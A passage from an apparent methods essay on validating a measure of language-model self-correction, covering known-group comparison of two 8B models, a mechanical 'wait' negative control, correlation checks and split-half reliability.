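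### Checking the measure on known cases

Even if all of this works, the revision rate may not measure self-regulation. Applying the protocol to models that ought to differ could test this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B come from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained the second on 600,000 reasoning traces that included corrections. When their own text contained an error, the first solved 1.9 per cent of Tsui's GSM8K problems and the second solved 59.9 per cent. If the protocol finds no difference between them, it is probably not sensitive enough.

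The experimenter also needs a case that should fail. She could tell a model to write "wait" after every third step, whatever the step contains. The word would then be common in every cell, but revisions should not become more closely tied to errors. If the model's self-regulation score rises anyway, the scoring is counting outward signs of self-regulation as the real thing.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies construct validity to language model benchmarks, adds that a score should correlate with tests of similar abilities and not with tests of different ones. Across a group of models, the effect of a planted error without a request should predict how often each model corrects its natural mistakes. The length of a model's replies and how closely it follows formatting instructions should predict that rate less well.

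These correlations depend on how consistent the measure is. To check this, the experimenter can score each model separately on two halves of the wordings and see how well the two sets of scores agree. As Lin explains, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the highest correlation the experimenter could observe is about 0.63, even if the two abilities are the same.
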